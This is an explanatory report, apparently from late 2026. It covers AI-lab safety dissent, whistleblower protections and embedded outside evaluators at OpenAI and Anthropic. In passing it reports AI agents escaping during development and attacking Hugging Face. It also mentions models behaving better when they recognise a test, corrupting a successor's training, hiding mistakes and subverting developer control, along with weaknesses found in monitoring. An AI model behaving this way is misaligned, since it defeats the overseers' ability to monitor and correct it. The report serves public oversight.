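If the report about the two employees is accurate, it is stronger evidence of how OpenAI treats internal criticism than the dismissals are. The employees' warning was specific, reached people who could act on it, and concerned a weakness that mattered soon afterwards.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar charge when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he blamed the attack on an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of withholding information from state investigators. Bonta has yet to prove these claims, which concern how OpenAI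 tested its models and answered his office, not why it dismissed the three. But the case could make documents about earlier warnings public, as lawsuits did at Meta.

### Four resignations and what they were about

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertisements in ChatGPT, which the company had just begun to test. She explained in a New York Times essay that people had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and that she thought advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit this. She expected the need for revenue to weaken whatever rules the company set at the start, though she didn't object to advertising itself. OpenAI had promised in January that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations, but those promises covered the initial rules and didn't address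 her prediction that such rules would weaken.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned the same week. In a letter to colleagues that he posted on X, he warned that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He was complaining about culture and gave no example of a decision that Anthropic had got wrong, which left the company little to answer. Anthropic thanked him and told CNN that he had not been its head of safety, which was a fair correction because some headlines had exaggerated his position.

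Jacob Coxon objected to the strategy of building frontier AI. He left Anthropic in September, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then endorsed the idea of pacing development, and so did Altman. Amodei thus accepted part of Coxon's objection, but Anthropic kept building frontier models.

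David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including Astra's, resigned in October, complaining mainly about the company's safety culture. In his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes at length, he argued that AI developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

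His second demand was for new science showing that more capable models would behave safely when nobody was watching, before anyone built systems significantly more capable than today's. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said that nobody yet knows how to align such models, so more money and effort on existing methods would not be enough. A developer that accepted his demand would have to stop making its models much more capable until that science existed.

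The OpenAI employees thezvi quotes in reply were giving their own opinions. Joshua Achiam called Robinson's main criticism correct, and wrote that practices good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also agreed. He regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. He wrote that it had given companies a licence for sloppiness, because they released models with known flaws.

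An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed with Brundage and called iterative deployment a massive success. He argued that if further scaling now looks too dangerous, the industry will have learned that from releasing models. This argument holds for harms small enough to recover from, such as the Hugging Face attack, but not for an accident so large that nobody can try again.

### Leaving or staying

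People who resign can say what they think of the company, but they usually can't disclose their evidence because their duty of confidentiality normally continues after they leave. Sharma, for example, gave outsiders a conclusion without the evidence. Robinson was more useful because he made a claim that OpenAI could refute by naming a single safety engineer from another industry.

A resignation is also hard to dismiss as role-playing, since the person gives up a job to make the point. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in 2024, also gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it afterwards.

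Two chief executives endorsed slower development soon after Coxon resigned, so the resignation seems to have had an unusually large effect. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed politicians and the public, and METR's report had just revealed the attack's scale. The same resignation might have attracted much less attention at another time.

When a critic leaves, the developer also loses their knowledge. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major releases. A successor can learn the procedure but won't know which results people argued about before publication. The economist Albert Hirschman described a wider danger in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If the people who care most about quality are the first to leave, an organisation loses the members who would have complained most effectively, and its managers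 hear less criticism just as things get worse.

OpenAI's staff losses in 2024 fit that description. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and gave its work to other groups. Within weeks, Leike took his expertise to Anthropic, a competitor.

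Staying gives a critic access that no outsider has. Korbak was inside OpenAI when METR investigated, and he helped METR produce the report that shocked Coxon into resigning. He could not have done that if he had already left in protest. But staying can also lead to the silence that Thomson called the effectiveness trap. Speaking up does not always work either. Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI about its monitoring, but the tests continued.

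Whether it is better to stay or leave depends on the complaint. Someone who has found a fault that engineers could fix will usually achieve more by staying, at least until managers have refused to fix it. Someone who objects to building frontier AI at all, and whose leaders have long known the argument and rejected it, gives up less influence by leaving. If they stay, their own work also helps the company do what they oppose.

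### What developers promise their staff

OpenAI's departing employees once had to sign agreements not to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. When this became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce the clauses. Two months later, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's staff agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

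In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers asked for more protection in an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wanted companies to ban non-disparagement agreements about risks, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, but no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them.

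Developers have since adopted parts of this. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff may use the same route to question how the company applies the framework. In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a route to the board for reports about the official in charge. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns.

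Alphabet's and Meta's general codes of conduct forbid retaliation against people who report suspected misconduct. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI pledged to protect employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

These channels are mostly for reporting broken rules. A researcher who thinks a rule is too weak has no breach to report, but at OpenAI and Anthropic can still argue the point with managers. The company also decides whether it has retaliated. OpenAI's leaders investigated the three researchers, dismissed them, and then told the public that the dismissals had nothing to do with their opinions.

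Staff might get round this by talking to outside evaluators, but they cannot yet do so confidentially. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts an embedded assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also protect the company's secrets, because employees would not have to guess which app to use or which subjects to avoid.

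### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written largely for frontier AI. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for disclosing a breach of the law itself (for example, a false statement about catastrophic risk) or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a listed cause, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

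The protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover what they tell journalists or outside evaluators. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on their response, and normally inform their directors every quarter.

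SB 53 could matter to the three researchers if they went to court. Talking to METR or Greenblatt would not in itself be protected, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. Telling a manager that opaque models were creating a catastrophic danger might be protected, if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe it. If the researcher then showed that this warning had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. That would be hard to do without disclosing the details it has so far kept private.

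A 2019 EU directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report inside the company or to a public authority. They can also go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a confidential channel for reports in November 2025.

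The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to protecting staff who argue against a decision. Signatories promise to promote a healthy "risk culture". Signs of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risks, which are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, and not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities about those risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. The Code is not a law, so an employee who is dismissed after challenging a decision can't sue under it.

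Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to give similar protection across the United States. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell their managers, regulators or Congress about violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay.

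| | What a person may disclose | To whom | Does it cover someone who only disputes the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaches of the law, or a specific catastrophic danger | State and federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can act | No, unless the strategy creates a specific danger |
| EU directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or authorities; sometimes the public | No |
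| Code of Practice | Systemic risks | Authorities; staff may also challenge decisions internally | Partly, but an employee can't enforce it |
| Proposed US Act | Violations of federal law, security lapses, or a specific danger | Managers, regulators, Congress | Probably not |

Coxon could argue that building ever more capable models endangers everyone, and he might be right. But the word "specific" in SB 53 and the federal bill seems to require something narrower, such as a known fault in a particular model. A judge can much more easily decide whether a developer switched off its monitoring than whether humanity would be safer if Anthropic left the field to its competitors.

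An older California law may help some employees who criticise their company's strategy. It bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity, which could well include signing a public call for an international slowdown, but probably doesn't include arguing for one in a meeting at work.

There is a reasonable case for this gap. An organisation has to choose people who will carry out its strategy, and it could hardly function if it could never dismiss employees who opposed its purpose. But that is a stronger argument for moving a dissenter out of a job building models than for dismissing a safety researcher, whom the company employs to find out whether its approach is safe. A developer could promise in its safety staff's contracts not to dismiss them for any conclusion they report internally, including that the company should stop. This promise would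 put few secrets at risk, since the reports would stay inside the company, and employees could enforce it without proving that anyone had broken a law.

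## What do outside evaluators with inside access add?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Employees know what happens inside a developer but depend on it for their jobs, and the dismissals at OpenAI gave them a reason to be careful about speaking out. Outsiders have less to lose by speaking out, but they usually see only what the developer shows them. An embedded evaluator would see roughly what employees see but would be paid by someone else.

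Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". This was the first of three steps he proposed, followed by coordination between companies and cooperation between governments, and Anthropic took it without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. According to NPR, he promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

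### Why test from the inside?

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, for three reasons:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor.
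- The danger often depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who has only the model can't tell whether the monitoring covers every use of it, or what staff do after an alarm.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo hopes to be hired for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its case. OpenAI's agents escaped during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught the escape.

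Evaluators have also lacked information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that both shortages can make an evaluation less rigorous and its conclusions less certain. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Even so, the public learned far more about the attack from the investigation than it had known before.

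Anthropic gives another reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It can't publish everything relevant to its models' safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so what the developer lets them see and say matters a great deal.

### What Anthropic has agreed to

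Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give six METR employees inside access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

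Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require cuts only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

The exclusion of model architecture could matter, particularly for the new designs in which a model writes down less of its reasoning. METR can measure how much a model writes and whether the text matches its behaviour, but without knowing the design, it will find it harder to explain those measurements or predict how the next model will differ. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this is a key sticking point between evaluators and developers, because information that a company treats as a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks.

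Anthropic did not offer these terms from the start. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic publicly agreed the next day, and a source told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in the negotiations. It is unknown whether the publicity caused this change, but a public promise of access makes it harder for a company to refuse that access in later negotiations.

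Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy here than elsewhere, because a careless report by SecureBio could help somebody make a weapon. But Anthropic could protect against that by cutting dangerous details, as it can with METR, and does not need the power to block SecureBio's whole report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

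Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the flow of internal documents and to miss whatever they don't get to. This is a fair warning against treating METR's silence on a subject as approval. However, auditors rarely read everything, and sampling can work well as long as they choose the samples themselves and staff can't predict the choice.

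### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI had tried an embedded evaluation before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its offices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

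OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the removals on their own. A reader therefore can't tell whether a subject is missing because the evaluators found nothing or because OpenAI took it out. METR had got better terms in the spring for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

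On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different task. thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. The two are still negotiating the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
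- Transluce, a research lab, will judge how good and how complete OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

The table compares these agreements with the pilot and with Anthropic's. The payment entries for METR rely on its *Featured Research*, where METR says it accepts no compensation for such work, although developers have given it access and free use of their models.

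| Agreement | Who sets the scope? | Access to staff and data | Duration | Payment | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR (October) | Broad remit: models, safety practices and risk management | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | Under way since October | None | Yes, with no veto | Narrow categories; METR may dispute cuts in public |
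| OpenAI with METR and Redwood (July–August) | One agreed subject | Code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks | None for METR | Broad summary only | OpenAI could cut; evaluators could not disclose the cuts themselves |
| OpenAI with Apollo (November) | Four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods | Relevant code, data and training records; approved staff | Four months | Unclear | Two reports | OpenAI may request cuts; Apollo may explain their effect |
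| OpenAI with METR (November) | METR, within one training run | Versions of the model, with training and monitoring records | Unclear | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI with Transluce (November) | One agreed subject | Selected models, tests, safety-case documents and approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Unclear | Not about models used only inside OpenAI | Unclear |
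| OpenAI with Goodfire (November) | Agreed work on training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

METR has the most freedom of OpenAI's four evaluators because it can decide what to look for within the training run. As thezvi observes, Goodfire's task looks more like a contractor's than an assessor's. A developer may well benefit more from help with debugging than from another critical report, but the public should not count that help as oversight.

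### What Apollo may publish

In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes how six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, which Apollo had set out beforehand in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) as the minimum a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue:

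1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, to avoid a security risk, or because supplying it is technically infeasible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

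Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

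The promise about unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo finds that a particular reward in training taught a model to hide its mistakes. To show this, Apollo would have to describe the reward, which is probably a trade secret. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description as confidential, and Apollo couldn't prove that the real motive was embarrassment. The conclusion would still appear, but nobody outside could check it.

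Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. It can do so only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a weekend to speed up internal work. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it without OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI may still ask Apollo to cut details. If Apollo can't get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest and that Apollo therefore couldn't settle whether a model had ever attempted subversion, but readers would not learn that staff had switched off the monitor.

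Such a rule is reasonable because employees pass on rumours and can be wrong about what other teams do. Asking OpenAI to confirm a statement lets it correct a mistake before publication, but also tells it what somebody said. Since OpenAI chose the people Apollo could speak to, it may be able to guess who said it, and an employee who expects this will probably say less.

Readers can learn less from a refusal if OpenAI refuses often. Suppose Apollo requests attestations for 20 statements, 5 of them damaging. If OpenAI refuses the 5 damaging ones and 1 harmless one, five of the six refusals concern damaging statements, and readers should be suspicious. If it refuses the 5 damaging ones and 10 harmless ones, only a third do, which is little more than the quarter readers would have assumed anyway. A company with something to hide could therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing harmless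 requests too. Apollo could partly counter this by reporting how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, if it is allowed to publish those numbers.

Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions of its own work an essential part of the agreement, and that right has already been useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Outsiders would have known much less about the restrictions under the terms of the summer pilot. If Apollo does end without a finding, readers will at least be able to distinguish that from a finding that all is well.

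### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

OpenAI's evaluators have much less access than an ordinary employee. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

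Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all, given what Altman had promised. He and the other two researchers think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

Under these agreements, as thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. An evaluator could find that OpenAI's tests are excellent without discovering that a manager had ignored the results. Transluce may come closest to checking this in 2027, when it expects to learn how test results inform decisions to release a model.

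OpenAI says it is giving outsiders deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and must balance this against security and confidentiality. In a statement to NPR, the company said that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

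The security concern is genuine, because an evaluator who has seen one developer's methods may later take a job with another. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An organisation of METR's size can't protect secrets as well as a company that spends billions on computers.

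Security explains some of OpenAI's restrictions better than others. Company laptops that stay in the building make theft harder. A list of employees approved to speak with evaluators does less for secrecy, since OpenAI can already ask for confidential material to be cut from the reports. The list also gives the company influence over which opinions the evaluators hear. An evaluator checking whether managers kept a promise would mostly need minutes, emails and test results, which are less valuable to a competitor than the training methods Apollo and METR will see. Anthropic has similar secrets and competitors, yet it has given METR broader access.

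OpenAI may be right to start small. The four projects are useful in themselves, and thezvi is glad they are happening, despite thinking they fall well short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. But it is unclear whether OpenAI regards them as a beginning. When it announced them, it cited its commitments under a White House agreement but not Altman's pledge, which was much more demanding.

### Can a developer capture an outsider?

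In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this standard. It takes no payment for its evaluations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million from funders over six months, so it could survive without any developer's goodwill.

METR couldn't do the same work, though. Its standing with its funders and the public depends partly on seeing things that other outsiders don't, and developers decide whether it keeps that access. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. An evaluator that writes an unwelcome report may get a narrower agreement the next year or be replaced, much as an employee who writes one may lose a job.

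Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom American regulators place in the largest banks, but the history of bank supervision is discouraging. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found in interviews that supervisors habitually deferred to the banks. One said that he saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The Federal Reserve paid the supervisors, and the banks couldn't dismiss them, but independent pay was not enough because they worked beside bankers every day and relied on them for information.

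An outside evaluator is harder to capture than a member of staff for three reasons. First, it can work for several developers, so losing one does it less damage. METR has examined four developers. Second, an evaluator can report publicly that a developer has cut its access, which would embarrass a company that had promised more. Third, there are few credible evaluators, so a developer that drives one away may struggle to replace it. RAND had the same advantage in 1962, when its president threatened to close it and the Air Force gave in.

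That last advantage may not last. If more evaluators appear, a developer can choose the one that asks for the least, as bond issuers could with credit-rating agencies, and an evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work. OpenAI already has different terms with each of its four evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a common design for all developers and evaluators, which would make it harder for evaluators to undercut each other.

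Working closely with a developer creates other ties. Apollo helped OpenAI stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. Its experience makes it well qualified, but it may be slow to find fault with methods it helped test. The Information reported, as cited by thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible sale would give any company's staff a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

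So far there is little evidence that METR has been captured. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it disagreed with major parts of the company's reasoning. But the embedded arrangements are only weeks or months old, and the bank supervisors' deference to banks became obvious only after a disaster.

Even an evaluator who stays independent may have little effect on the developer's doctrine. Under most of the agreements, evaluators test whether particular safety claims are true. Apollo could show that one of its four claims is false, and by Apollo's reasoning the developer could not then safely continue. Yet the terms Apollo has described give it the right to publish but no power to stop a training run. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

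### What laws and agreements require

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says they agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

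Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the Accord when they announced their evaluators. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal models. Both arrangements satisfy the pledge, so it does little to settle how much an evaluator should be allowed to see or say.

The European Union's Code of Practice is more detailed. Developers that sign its safety chapter must normally have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. They propose a standard way of describing levels of access, which would at least let regulators compare one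 agreement with another.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the contracts described above, because a developer can't end the audits after a report it dislikes.

Factories in Gujarat had a legal duty to obtain independent audits, but false readings were common until the factories could no longer choose and pay their auditors. An audit law for AI would need to settle who appoints the auditors, what they may see, and what question they must answer. Auditors who only check whether a developer followed its safety policy would fill the gap in OpenAI's agreements, but they would have no reason to ask whether the policy was good enough.
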